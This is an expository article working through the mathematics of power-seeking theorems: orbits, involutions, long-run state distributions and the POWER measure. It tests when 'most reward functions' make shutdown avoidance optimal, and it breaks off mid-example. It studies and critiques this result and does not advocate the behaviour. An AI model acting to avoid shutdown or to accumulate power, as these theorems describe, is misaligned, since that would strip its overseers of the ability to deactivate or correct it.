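# Permutation and orbit-counting arguments for "most reward functions" in power-seeking theorems

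## What are reward functions, cycles and farsighted agents?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that choose the best possible actions for achieving a goal. Their best-known claim is that in some environments, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to avoid shutdown. A reward function here is a list of numbers, one for each situation the agent can be in, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Here, "most" means that if the numbers in any such list are reassigned to the situations in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting lists make staying on strictly better as make shutdown strictly better.

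Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the claim (the paper was published at NeurIPS in 2021, and later writers cite it by that year). The result led them to worry that a misbehaving agent may stop designers who count on being able to deactivate it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the argument to agents that do not choose optimally. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about how an agent will behave from this kind of count.

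### An environment with eight states

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, a probability distribution over the next state. A policy is a rule that picks the agent's action in every state. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) sets out a general form in which a policy may randomise and the reward may depend on the action as well as the state. Turner and colleagues consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state, and rewards that depend on the state alone. The agent receives a state's reward each time it visits that state. With eight states, a reward function is therefore a list of eight real numbers, which can be moved from one state to another.

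Most of the paper's illustrations use the same small environment, where the outcome of every action is certain. Its layout is shown below, with plain names beside the paper's symbols.

| State | Symbol | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ★ | Off, L-entry or R-entry |
| Off | ∅ | Off only |
| L-entry | ℓ◁ | L1 or L2 |
| L1 (lower left) | ℓ↙ | L1 or L2 |
| L2 (upper left) | ℓ↖ | L1 only |
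| R-entry | r▷ | R1 or R2 |
| R1 (lower right) | r↘ | R1 or R2 |
| R2 (upper right) | r↗ | R1 or R2 |

An agent starts in a lobby with an off switch and a room on either side. It leaves the lobby on its first move and never returns, and if it enters a room, it stays there. The rooms differ only in that the agent cannot wait in L2 and has to move to L1 and come back.

A state is a one-state cycle (a "1-cycle" in the paper) if some action keeps the agent there. Off, L1, R1 and R2 are all 1-cycles. Off is also terminal, meaning that every action keeps the agent there, and such models usually represent shutdown this way. The two terms are easy to confuse, and Thorstad uses "1-cycle" for terminal states only. In Turner and colleagues' usage, an agent can enter a 1-cycle such as L1 and later leave, but it can never leave Off.

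### Discounting, and what happens without it

How much later rewards count depends on the discount rate, γ, a number from 0 to 1. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on values that path at

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Dewanto and Gallagher describe two natural readings of γ. It may express a preference for having rewards sooner, or it may represent risk, with a chance of 1 − γ at every step that something outside the agent's control ends the run. As γ falls towards 0, the agent at Start cares only about its next state, so it compares the rewards of Off, L-entry and R-entry and ignores the size of the rooms behind the two entries. A farsighted agent is one whose γ is close to 1.

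A small example shows the effect of farsightedness. The reward is 100 in L-entry, 1 in L1, 2 in R1 and 0 everywhere else. The best route on the left collects 100 once and then 1 at every later step. The best route on the right collects nothing at R-entry and then 2 at every later step. Counting from arrival at the entry, the left route is worth 100 + γ/(1 − γ) and the right route is worth 2γ/(1 − γ).

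| γ | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 109 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 198 |
| 0.999 | 1,099 | 1,998 |

The order reverses at γ = 100/101, slightly above 0.99. Raising the reward in L-entry to a million only moves that point closer to 1.

At γ = 1, both sums grow without limit, so they can't be used to compare the routes. The usual alternative is the average reward, which is the limit of the sum of the first T rewards divided by T, as T grows. The left route averages 1 + 99/T, which tends to 1, and the right route averages 2 − 2/T, which tends to 2. Their totals are equal after 101 steps, and the right route's total is higher from then on. No finite reward along the way can change which route has the higher long-run average, because dividing that reward by T shrinks its contribution to zero. A policy is average-optimal if it achieves the highest possible long-run average from every state.

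(There is a finer standard for farsighted agents, and it is worth keeping apart from this one. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1. Suppose R2 holds 9, R1 holds 7 and the rest hold 0. Going from R-entry straight to R2 and staying there gives an average of 9, and so does stopping in R1 for one step first. The average criterion accepts both routes. Blackwell optimality accepts only the direct one, which collects 2 more along the way. When Turner and colleagues write of the optimal policies "at γ = 1" they mean a limit of this finer kind, but their shutdown result is about average-optimal policies.)

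### Where the agent spends the long run

Once rewards on the way have dropped out, two policies can differ in value only through the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the limit. Turner and colleagues call this set of shares a recurrent state distribution; "long-run distribution" will do. They obtain it from discounted visit counts. For the policy that goes left and then stays in L1, the counts are 1 for Start, γ for L-entry and γ²/(1 − γ) for L1. These add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ turns them into shares:

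- Start: 1 − γ
- L-entry: γ(1 − γ)
- L1: γ²

As γ approaches 1, the shares approach 0, 0 and 1. If the agent instead alternates between L1 and L2, the shares counted from its arrival in L1 are 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ), and both approach one half.

A policy's average reward is each state's share multiplied by its reward, summed over the states. So the agent at Start is, in effect, choosing among long-run distributions. The table of moves above allows 96 policies, but from Start they produce only 11 different paths, which settle into six long-run distributions.

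| Long-run behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in Off | R(Off) |
| Stay in L1 | R(L1) |
| Alternate L1 and L2 | ½R(L1) + ½R(L2) |
| Stay in R1 | R(R1) |
| Stay in R2 | R(R2) |
| Alternate R1 and R2 | ½R(R1) + ½R(R2) |

The last row is redundant. Alternating between R1 and R2 earns the mean of their rewards, which is never larger than the larger of the two. If the rewards differ, the agent does better by staying in the state with the higher reward; if they are equal, alternating ties with staying. No reward function therefore makes alternating the single best choice. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated, and leaving it out never changes the best average the agent can reach.

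The same reason does not rule out the alternation on the left, because the agent cannot stay in L2. If L2 has reward 10 and every other state has reward 0, moving back and forth earns 5 per step on average, and all other long-run behavior earns 0. Five long-run distributions can therefore each be uniquely optimal for some reward function: one in Off, two in the left room and two in the right.

### Moving the rewards around

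A permutation φ of the states produces a new reward function by giving each state φ(s) the reward that s had. This changes the rewards but not the environment, so the agent can make the same moves as before and the six long-run distributions stay the same.

Thorstad gives an example on these eight states. He starts with a list of rewards that favours shutdown and makes two different exchanges, applying each to the original list.

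| | Off | Start | L-entry | L1 | L2 | R-entry | R1 | R2 | Best long-run choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Off |
| Exchange Off and R2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Stay in R2 |
| Exchange Off and L1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stay in L1 |

Both exchanges are involutions. An involution is a permutation that swaps states in pairs and leaves the others where they are, so applying it twice restores the original. Sending Off's reward to L1, L1's to R1 and R1's back to Off is a permutation but not an involution, because it takes three applications to restore the original.

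The orbit of a reward function is the set of distinct reward functions you can get by permuting it. Turner and colleagues define orbits for probability distributions over reward functions, and a single reward function is the special case with no uncertainty. With eight states an orbit can be very large, but with three it is small enough to write out in full. Turner and Tadepalli do this for a simplified version of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills the player immediately, the player survives to eat a cherry, or the player survives to eat an apple. Each reward function in the orbit assigns the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in a different order.

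| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | How it comes from the first row | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | No change | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Exchange ghost and cherry | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Exchange ghost and apple | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Exchange cherry and apple | Ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Ghost to cherry, cherry to apple, apple to ghost | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Ghost to apple, apple to cherry, cherry to ghost | Apple |

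Immediate death is the best ending in two of the six rows, and survival is best in the other four. This is because each of the three endings gets the 10 in two rows, and two of the endings are ways to survive. The details of ghosts and fruit don't affect the count.

Orbits are smaller when rewards repeat, because swapping two equal numbers changes nothing. The list (10, 0, 0) has an orbit of three, and (5, 5, 5) has an orbit of one. In the eight-state example, eight different rewards give an orbit of 40,320 members, while Thorstad's list, with its repeated 2s, 1s and 0s, gives 1,680. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so a statement that holds in every orbit takes every reward function into account.

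The eight-state example also has an orbit small enough to check by hand. It consists of the reward functions that give one state a reward of 1 and the other seven 0, so it has eight members, one for each place the 1 can go. If the 1 is in Off, shutdown is best. If it is in L1, L2, R1 or R2, staying on is best (for L2 the agent has to alternate, and averages ½ per step). If it is in Start, L-entry or R-entry, the agent can collect it at most once, so every long-run average is 0 and shutdown ties with everything else. Staying on is therefore best for four members, shutdown is best for one, and the two tie for three.

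## How does swapping states show that the larger set of cycles wins?

Eight reward functions are easy to check one by one, but most orbits in the eight-state example are far larger, and there are infinitely many of them. A general proof therefore has to compare the two sides without listing every reward function. Turner and colleagues find a single exchange of states that turns every reward function favouring the smaller set of destinations into one favouring the larger set. No two reward functions turn into the same one, so in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

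The general result, Theorem 6.13, compares two sets of long-run distributions, A and a larger set B, that the agent can reach from the same state. A reward function counts for A if A contains an option with the highest long-run average reward available anywhere and B does not. It counts for B if the reverse is true. If both sets contain a best option, or neither does, the reward function counts as a tie.

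The theorem has two conditions. First, B must contain a copy of A, meaning some involution turns every option in A into an option in B. Second, the options outside both sets must share no states with the options inside them (dominated options are exempt). If both conditions hold, every orbit has at least as many members that count for B as for A, a relation Turner and colleagues write as ≥most.

The proof is easiest to follow for one known reward function r. We also ignore the outside options at first and compare only A and B.

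### One swap reverses the result

In the eight-state example, let A be what the agent can do forever in the left room and B what it can do forever in the right room.

- A: stay in L1, or alternate between L1 and L2
- B: stay in R1, stay in R2, or alternate between R1 and R2

Let φ exchange L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. It turns staying in L1 into staying in R1, and it turns the alternation on the left into the alternation on the right. Both results are in B, so B contains a copy of A. Staying in R2 is the one option in B that is not part of the copy. (The alternation on the right is never the single best choice, but the proof needs it here, as the image of the alternation on the left.)

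M(X, r) is the highest average reward that any option in the set X earns under r. φX is the set you get by applying φ to every option in X, and φr is the reward function you get by moving the rewards in the same way.

The first step is that moving the options and the rewards together changes nothing. Suppose L1 holds 5 and L2 holds 9, so that alternating between them averages 7. After the exchange, the 5 is in R1 and the 9 is in R2, and the alternation has moved to R1 and R2 as well. It still averages 7, because each share of time still multiplies the same reward. So for any set X,

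M(φX, φr) = M(X, r).

In matrix form, let P be the permutation matrix of φ. An option x is worth xᵀr before the swap and (Px)ᵀ(Pr) = xᵀPᵀPr after it. PᵀP is the identity, so the value is unchanged. Lemma E.17 in the paper is a broader version of this result that also covers averages over many possible reward functions. The result holds for any vectors, regardless of which moves the agent can make. This matters because φB includes "stay in L2", which is impossible in this environment. The proof uses the value of that option only for comparison, so the agent doesn't have to be able to take it.

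The second step uses two containments. By assumption, φA is part of B. Applying φ to both sides shows that A is part of φB, because φ undoes itself and so φφA is A. The best option in a set is never worse than the best option in a part of it.

A strictly beats B under some reward functions, for example L1 = 5, L2 = 9, R1 = 2 and R2 = 4. Here the left room's best is 7, from alternating, and the right room's best is 4, from staying in R2. The table lists the steps of the argument, from M(A, φr) at the top to M(B, φr) at the bottom.

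| Step | Reason | Here |
|---|---|---|
| M(A, φr) ≤ M(φB, φr) | A is part of φB | 3 ≤ 4 |
| M(φB, φr) = M(B, r) | Options and rewards moved together | 4 = 4 |
| M(B, r) < M(A, r) | A beats B under r | 4 < 7 |
| M(A, r) = M(φA, φr) | Options and rewards moved together | 7 = 7 |
| M(φA, φr) ≤ M(B, φr) | φA is part of B | 7 ≤ 9 |

After the swap, the rewards are L1 = 2, L2 = 4, R1 = 5 and R2 = 9, and the right room wins 9 to 3. The reasons in the middle column don't depend on these particular numbers, so whenever A strictly beats B under r, B strictly beats A under φr.

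### From one swap to a count

The third step is to compare how many reward functions in an orbit favour A and how many favour B. Applying φ to any member that favours A gives a member of the same orbit that favours B. Different reward functions give different results, because applying φ again recovers the original function. So at least as many members of the orbit favour B as favour A. This is Lemma E.16 in the paper. Counting ties towards B, B does at least as well as A in at least half of every orbit.

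In the simplified Pac-Man game, which has three endings, swapping the ghost and the cherry turns the two rows in which the ghost is best into the two rows in which the cherry is best. It also swaps the two rows in which the apple is best with each other. The cherry rows match the ghost rows in number, and the apple rows are extra, so survival is best in four rows and the ghost in two.

Turner and Tadepalli state the counting step without averages or optimal choice. They consider a rule that chooses between A and B based on a parameter, and call it simply retargetable if one permutation of the parameter turns every choice of A into a choice of B. Their Proposition 3.4 shows that, for any such rule, at least as many members of each orbit lead to B as to A.

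The argument must apply the same permutation to every reward function. If the permutation could vary, the argument could reach false conclusions. In Pac-Man, swapping the ghost's reward with that of the best fruit makes immediate death the best ending in all four rows where survival had been best. This would seem to show that death wins at least four of the six rows, when it wins only two. The count is wrong because some different rows become the same row after the swap. With rewards listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, swapping the ghost and cherry rewards turns (5, 10, 0) into (10, 5, 0), and swapping the ghost and apple rewards turns (0, 5, 10) into the same row. A fixed permutation always sends different rows to different rows, so it can't send four rows to two. This is why, as Turner and Tadepalli point out, the two fruit endings can't be retargeted back to the single ghost.

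### Where a strict majority comes from

Lemma E.16 alone guarantees only that B wins at least as often as A. B can win more often, because the swap turns every win for A into a win for B but need not reverse all of B's wins. This happens, for example, if the rewards in the right room are changed to 8 and 2.

| | L1 | L2 | R1 | R2 | Left room's best | Right room's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
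| First list | 5 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| After the swap | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Second list | 5 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| After the swap | 8 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

With the second list, the right room wins 8 to 7 before the swap and 9 to 8 after it, so the pair adds two members to B's count and none to A's. No pair can add two to A's count, because if A wins in one member, B must win in the other.

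The rooms differ because a 9 in R2 counts in full, while a 9 in L2 counts only half. If the agent couldn't stay in R2 either, the two rooms would be exact copies, the swap would reverse B's wins as well as A's, and the two counts would be equal in every orbit.

How often the extra option matters depends on the rewards. If the other four states stay at 0 and the numbers 2, 4, 5 and 9 are arranged in L1, L2, R1 and R2 in all 24 ways, each room wins 12 times. Whichever room has the 9 wins, because even a 9 in L2 next to a 2 in L1 averages 5.5, and the right room's best is then 5. With 2, 5, 8 and 9 instead, the right room wins 16 times and the left room 8, because a 9 in L2 next to a 2 or a 5 in L1 averages less than the 8 then in the right room.

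The 24 arrangements are only part of each orbit, since the rewards can also move to the other four states. In the full orbit of the first list, the right room does get a strict majority. If the 9 is in L2, a 0 is in L1 and the 5 is in R1, the left room averages 4.5 and the right room wins with 5. After the swap, the right room wins again with 9.

### Why the swap has to undo itself

The first row of the proof needs A to be part of φB, which holds because φ sends A into B and is an involution. A permutation that sends A into B but is not an involution may not reverse the comparison between A and B.

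A permutation can turn one option into another without reversing which has the higher reward, as an example with three states shows. The agent can stay forever in state 1, 2 or 3, and the rewards for these states are (2, 1, 3). Let A be staying in state 1 and B be staying in state 2, and let φ send 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. This turns A into B, but it also moves the reward of 3 from state 3 to state 1, so the new rewards are (3, 2, 1). A has a higher reward than B both before the rotation (2 to 1) and after it (3 to 2).

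The second half of the proof still works here, because A's old reward of 2 has moved to B, so B is worth at least 2. The first half, which is supposed to keep A's new value low, fails. Under an involution, A receives its new rewards from its copy in B, and those were too low to beat A. Under the rotation, A receives its new reward from state 3, and the assumption that A beats B puts no limit on that reward. Exchanging states 1 and 2 and leaving state 3 alone gives (1, 2, 3), and B wins as the theorem requires.

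The proof only needs φ and its reverse to each send A into B, which is a slightly weaker condition than φ being an involution that sends A into B. A rotation can sometimes meet it. In Pac-Man, suppose φ sends the ghost's reward to the cherry, the cherry's to the apple and the apple's to the ghost. Then φ turns both ghost rows into cherry rows, and its reverse turns them into apple rows. Turner and colleagues' definition of a copy requires an involution, which is simpler to state and check.

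### Keeping the other destinations out of it

So far we have compared the two rooms only with each other. The theorem is about the best option overall, so after the swap B must also beat the remaining destinations, which form the set C. In the comparison between the two rooms, C contains only Off.

Suppose that A contains the best option under r, so that nothing in C beats it. If the swap leaves alone every state that C uses, then C is worth exactly as much after the swap as before. B is now worth at least what A used to be worth. Putting these together,

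M(C, φr) = M(C, r) ≤ M(A, r) ≤ M(B, φr),

and C can't beat B after the swap either.

An involution can turn A into a part of B and still change C. Suppose the rewards are those in the first list, with 0 in Off and 100 in Start. Start's reward doesn't affect the long-run average, so the left room is best with 7. If we swap the two rooms as before but also swap Off with Start, the right room still beats the left by 9 to 3, but shutdown is best because Off now has 100.

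We can repair such an involution using the disjointness condition. Since C shares no states with A or B, we can keep the part of φ that moves A onto its copy and leave all other states fixed. The repaired swap still exchanges the two rooms, and it leaves Off and Start in place.

(The published proof is slightly too generous about which part to keep. Turner and colleagues keep φ on every state that appears in A or B, and this may not leave a permutation. Suppose A uses state 1, B uses states 2 and 3, C uses state 4, and φ exchanges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Keeping φ on states 1, 2 and 3 sends 3 to 4 while 4 stays where it is, so two rewards end up in one state. Keeping φ only on the states of A and of its copy fixes this, because φ exchanges those states among themselves. The rest of the proof goes through as before.)

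When a remaining option shares a state with A or B, no such repair is possible, and the theorem's conclusion can be false. The eight-state example contains such a case if A is staying in Off and B is staying in L1 only. Exchanging Off and L1 is an involution that turns A into B, but one of the remaining options, alternating between L1 and L2, shares L1 with B.

Suppose the reward is 5 in Off, 6 in L2 and 0 everywhere else. Off is best because staying there earns 5, while alternating between L1 and L2 averages 3. Swapping the rewards of Off and L1 moves the 5 to L1 and leaves the 6 in L2. Staying in L1 now earns 5, which beats Off, but alternating averages 5.5. The swap therefore takes a win from A and gives it to the alternation, which is in neither set.

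This is enough to upset the count. The rewards 6 and 5 and six 0s have an orbit of 56 members.

| Where the 6 is | Staying in Off is best | Staying in L1 is best |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 7 | 0 |
| L1 | 0 | 7 |
| L2 | 1 | 0 |
| R1 or R2 | 0 | 0 |
| Start, L-entry or R-entry | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |

Off wins by 11 to 10, even though B contains a copy of A. Moving the alternation from the remaining options into B leaves only R1 and R2 among those options, which restores disjointness. In the same orbit, the left room as a whole beats Off by 17 to 11.

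Disjointness holds automatically for the claim about shutdown. A is staying in Off and B is every other long-run distribution, so there is no third destination for the swap to disturb.

### When the reward function is uncertain

Turner and colleagues state the theorem for probability distributions over reward functions, because someone predicting an agent's behaviour may not know exactly what it will optimise. For such a distribution D, applying φ to a reward function drawn from D gives a draw from φD. A member of D's orbit now counts for A if it makes A more likely than B to contain a best option.

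If A contains a best option under a reward function r, then B contains one under φr. This holds for every r that can be drawn from D, so the probability that A contains a best option under D is at most the probability that B contains one under φD. The same argument works starting from φD. Applying φ again gives D, so A's probability under φD is at most B's probability under D.

Suppose D gives a 70% chance to the first list of rewards and a 30% chance to the second, with reward 0 in the other four states. Left is best under the first list and right is best under the second. After the swap, right is best under both.

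| | Chance that the left room is best | Chance that the right room is best |
|---|---|---|
| D | 70% | 30% |
| φD | 0% | 100% |

The order, 0 ≤ 30 < 70 ≤ 100, is the same as in the proof for a single reward function. In general, if A is more likely than B to contain a best option under D, then B is more likely than A to contain one under φD. Lemma E.16 then gives the count as before, but of distributions instead of reward functions.

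Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, say uniformly between 0 and 10. Permuting the states doesn't change the resulting distribution over reward functions, so its orbit has only one member. That member can't favour A, because the orbit would then need another member that favours B. So B is at least as likely as A to contain a best option.

Turner and colleagues use distributions of this kind to prove the second half of Theorem 6.13. If some option in B lies outside the copy of A and is uniquely best for some reward function, then A does worse than B in at least one orbit. In the eight-state example, that option is staying in R2. Without it, the left room and its copy on the right would be equally likely to be best, by symmetry. Adding it back can't help the left room and sometimes makes it lose. With 8 in L1, 2 in L2, 5 in R1 and 9 in R2, the left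 room's 8 beats the copy's 7 but loses to the 9. Rewards close to these have some chance of occurring, so the right room is strictly more likely to be best.

The same swap also works for averages. Turner and colleagues use POWER to measure how much control a state gives the agent. With no discounting, POWER is the best long-run average reward available from the state, averaged over the distribution of reward functions. Their Lemma E.24 repeats the proof with this average in place of the chance of being best. For the 70–30 mixture above, the POWER of L-entry is 7 and that of R-entry is 5.2. After the swap, L-entry has 4.5 and R-entry has 9. Disjointness isn't necessary here, because the comparison depends only on what is available from each of the two states, not on any third destination.

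If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the POWER of Off is 1/2, that of L1 is 7/12 and that of R1 is 2/3. For other distributions, the lemma shows that Off has no more POWER than L1 in most members of each orbit, and that L1 has no more than R1 in most members. Turner and colleagues warn against combining these results into one ranking, because the two inequalities may hold for different members. The lemma therefore does not establish that all three states follow that order in most members.

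## When does the swapping argument apply, and when does it fail?

The argument works only if the swap turns everything the agent can do on one side into something it can do on the other. How much has to match depends on the discount rate γ. If γ is below 1, every state along the way affects the agent's choice, so whole paths have to match step by step. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, only the long-run distributions over states have to match. Turner and colleagues prove a result for each case. Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on their model, so the limits of these results matter beyond that one paper.

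### Matching whole paths

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, available in the same state s. It holds at every discount rate from 0 to 1. Its main condition is that a single involution turns every path starting with a′ into a path starting with a. The new path must reach each corresponding state at the same step as the old one, because later rewards are worth less. The other condition is that no third action in s leads to states the agent can reach through a or a′. This condition serves the same purpose as disjointness in Theorem 6.13. If both conditions hold, then in every orbit a is optimal without a′ at least as often as the reverse.

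In the eight-state example, going left and going right at Start meet both conditions, provided that swapping the two rooms also swaps L-entry with R-entry. The swap turns the four possible paths on the left into four of the six on the right. In the other two, the agent ends up staying in R2, which it enters either directly or after one step in R1. The direct path is the only optimal one for some reward functions, so right is strictly ahead in at least one orbit whenever 0 < γ < 1.

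Shutdown already falls outside the proposition. An agent that chooses Off reaches its final state after one step. The swap must keep Start fixed, so it would have to map this path to another where the agent moves once and then stays there. The only other first moves are to L-entry and R-entry, and the agent can't stay in either.

Turner and colleagues also discuss a robot in a room with a vase, and write that Proposition 6.9 "suggests" that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately. They are right to be cautious, because a robot that can walk off in several directions can usually reach the same places through more than one first move, which the condition about third actions does not allow.

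### Matching only the destinations

Theorem 6.13 drops the requirement about timing. Staying in Off and staying in R1 match as long-run distributions, however many steps the agent needs to reach R1. Turner and colleagues expect the theorem to apply to many environments that reinforcement learning researchers use, because these tend to be regular in space. For example, if a robot can navigate three similar rooms, its long-run options split into three similar sets, one for each room.

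The theorem, however, covers only agents that maximise average reward. In the abstract of the published version, Turner and colleagues apply this restriction to their claim about larger sets of terminal states. They leave it to future work to connect average optimality with optimality at discount rates just below 1.

That connection can't be simple. Suppose Start leads either to Off or to Hall 1, Hall 1 leads to Hall 2, and Hall 2 leads to two rooms, East and West, where the agent can stay forever. Take the orbit of reward functions that give one of the six states reward 0 and the others reward 1.

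| Where the 0 is | Best choice for any γ strictly between 0 and 1 | Best choice by long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Staying on | Staying on |
| Hall 1 | Shutdown | Tie |
| Hall 2 | Shutdown | Tie |
| East, West or Start | Tie | Tie |

Under long-run average reward, one reward function favors staying on and none favors shutdown, as the theory requires. With any discounting, two favor shutdown and one favors staying on, because an agent that walks through a hall with reward 0 loses one unit of reward that it would have had in Off and never recovers it.

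This reversal does not require ties. With the rewards 0, 1000, 1001, 1002, 1003 and 1004, the orbit has 720 members. At γ = 0.99, shutdown is best in 400 of them and staying on in 320. By long-run average, shutdown is best in only 240. The discounted count matches the average count once γ is close enough to 1, because no two destinations have the same reward. But how close γ has to be depends on the rewards, and in this environment no discount rate strictly between 0 and 1 makes staying on best at least as often as shutdown in every orbit.

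Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies at γ ≈ 1 tend to seek power by accumulating resources. Their theorems for average reward don't settle the question.

### Staying, entering and shutting down

The claim about shutdown rests on Corollary 6.14. Suppose the agent can be sure of reaching state x and staying there, and the same is true of some other state y. Then in every orbit, the long-run distributions other than staying in x, taken together, do at least as well as staying in x. The proof swaps x and y and leaves everything else unchanged. If there is a third state where the agent can stay, staying in x does strictly worse in at least one orbit.

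The corollary concerns where an agent stays, and does not imply that the agent avoids entering x. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to idle in that particular spot, but they may cross it repeatedly. In the eight-state example, if L2 has reward 10 and every other state has 0, the best policy never stays in L1 but passes through it every second step.

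An agent that enters a terminal state stays there, so entering it and ending up in it are the same. If average-optimal agents tend not to end up in Off, they therefore tend not to enter it either. This step from the corollary to shutdown avoidance depends on modelling shutdown as a state the agent can't leave. If someone might restart the agent, shutdown would be more like the centre of the room, which an agent can enter without staying.

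Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man, using a fuller model than the three-ending game in Turner and Tadepalli. They keep the game's rules of movement but not its score, so the reward function can be anything. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final configuration. In their example, going left kills the player immediately, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run distributions. Many of these are one-state cycles, so for most reward functions, in the orbit sense, average-optimal policies don't go left.

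This is a weaker result than a preference for survival. As long as the ghosts keep moving, a living player can't stay in a single state of the game, so the other one-state cycles are presumably "game over" states too, with the player and the ghosts in different places. The swap then exchanges dying now with dying later somewhere else. Turner and colleagues do write that policies tend to avoid "immediately dying", and the word "immediately" matters. (The result also treats each final configuration as a separate state, and how finely a model divides up shutdown affects the count.)

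### One state against a cycle

The corollary requires at least one other state where the agent can stay. Being able to visit many other states is not enough. For example, an agent might alternate between Day and Night and be able to switch itself off during the Day. There are then three states and two long-run distributions: staying in Off, and spending half the time in Day and half in Night. The table shows two complete orbits.

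| Off | Day | Night | Average from staying on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | Staying on |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | Staying on |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Staying on |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | Shutdown |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | Shutdown |

Staying on is better than shutdown for two of the three reward functions in the orbit of (1, 0, 0), but worse for two of the three in the orbit of (0, 1, 1). So no claim about most reward functions holds in either direction.

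The swapping argument doesn't apply in this case. Staying in Off gives the three states shares of 1, 0 and 0, while alternating gives them 0, ½ and ½. A permutation moves shares between states without changing their sizes, so it can't turn 0, ½ and ½ into 1, 0 and 0.

With three different rewards, the share of the orbit in which shutdown wins depends on the middle one. Shutdown wins if Off has the highest reward and loses if it has the lowest. If Off has the middle reward, shutdown wins when that reward is above the midpoint of the other two. Shutdown therefore wins for four of the six members of the orbit when the rewards are 0, 6 and 10, but for only two when they are 0, 4 and 10.

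Making the cycle longer doesn't help. Suppose the agent cycles through a hundred states instead of two. If one state has reward 1 and the rest have 0, staying on is better for 100 of the 101 reward functions in the orbit, but if one state has reward 0 and the rest have 1, shutdown is better for 100 of the 101 in that orbit.

If the agent could also stay in Day, swapping Off with Day would restore the result. But Day and Night act as a clock, and the same problem arises in any model with a clock that never stops. The agent can stay in one state only if nothing in the model changes, which in many models is true only after shutdown.

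Random transitions can also break the match. Suppose that going left always takes the agent to a room where it stays, while going right takes it to a similar room 99% of the time and to a ditch, where it also stays, 1% of the time. The shares are now 1 on the left and 0.99 and 0.01 on the right, and no permutation turns one into the other. The two orbits above give the same results as before: right wins two of three when one of the three places has reward 1 and the others 0, and left wins two of three when one has 0 and the others 1. If going left carried the same 1% risk of a separate ditch, the swap would work again. The guarantee therefore survives randomness when both sides have the same probabilities, but a small difference is enough to remove it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to satisfy, and list sets that are "almost similar"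 as a topic for future work.

### What POWER measures

So far the question has been which choice is optimal. POWER, the measure of how much control a state gives the agent, also has a discounted form. Let V\*(s, γ) be the highest discounted sum of rewards that the agent can collect starting from s. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average is over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor in front turns the remaining sum into a reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

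If each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, Off stays at ½ (the average of one draw) and R1 stays at ⅔ (the average of the better of two) whatever the discount factor γ. L1 has (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to ⅔ when γ is near 0, since the agent can pick the better of L1 and L2 for its next step, and falls to 7/12 at γ = 1.

These figures hold for one reward distribution. If the agent's reward is certain to be 1 in Off and 0 elsewhere, Off has the highest POWER possible. Turner and colleagues therefore make their general claims about most reward distributions in each orbit. Under Proposition 6.6, a state s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions, at every γ, if the paths from s contain a copy of those from s′. Proposition 6.12 requires a copy of only the long-run state distributions, but it covers only γ = 1. Neither requires s to have copies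 of dominated options at s′.

Results about POWER extend from γ = 1 to lower discount rates more easily than results about optimality do, because POWER changes continuously with γ. If one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it still does at every discount rate close enough to 1. In the example with two halls, uniform rewards give Hall 1 a POWER of ½ + γ/6, which rises to ⅔, while Off stays at ½. How close γ has to be to 1 depends on the distribution, and if the two actions tie at γ = 1, continuity alone doesn't determine which leads to more POWER just below γ = 1.

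Moves that the agent can quickly undo hardly affect POWER when γ is high. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ (Proposition 5.5), which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

### When gaining POWER is a detour

An optimal agent does not always tend to choose the action that gives it more POWER. Turner and colleagues show this with a counterexample in an appendix. The version here reproduces their numbers and uses plain names for the five states. From Start, the agent can go to an Inn or straight to a Gate. At the Inn it can stay forever or go on to the Gate, and from the Gate it goes to East or West and stays there.

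Rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 1. From the Inn, the agent can end up in any of three places, so its POWER is ¾, the average of the best of three draws. From the Gate, it can end up in only two, so its POWER is ⅔. Going to the Inn therefore gives the agent more POWER.

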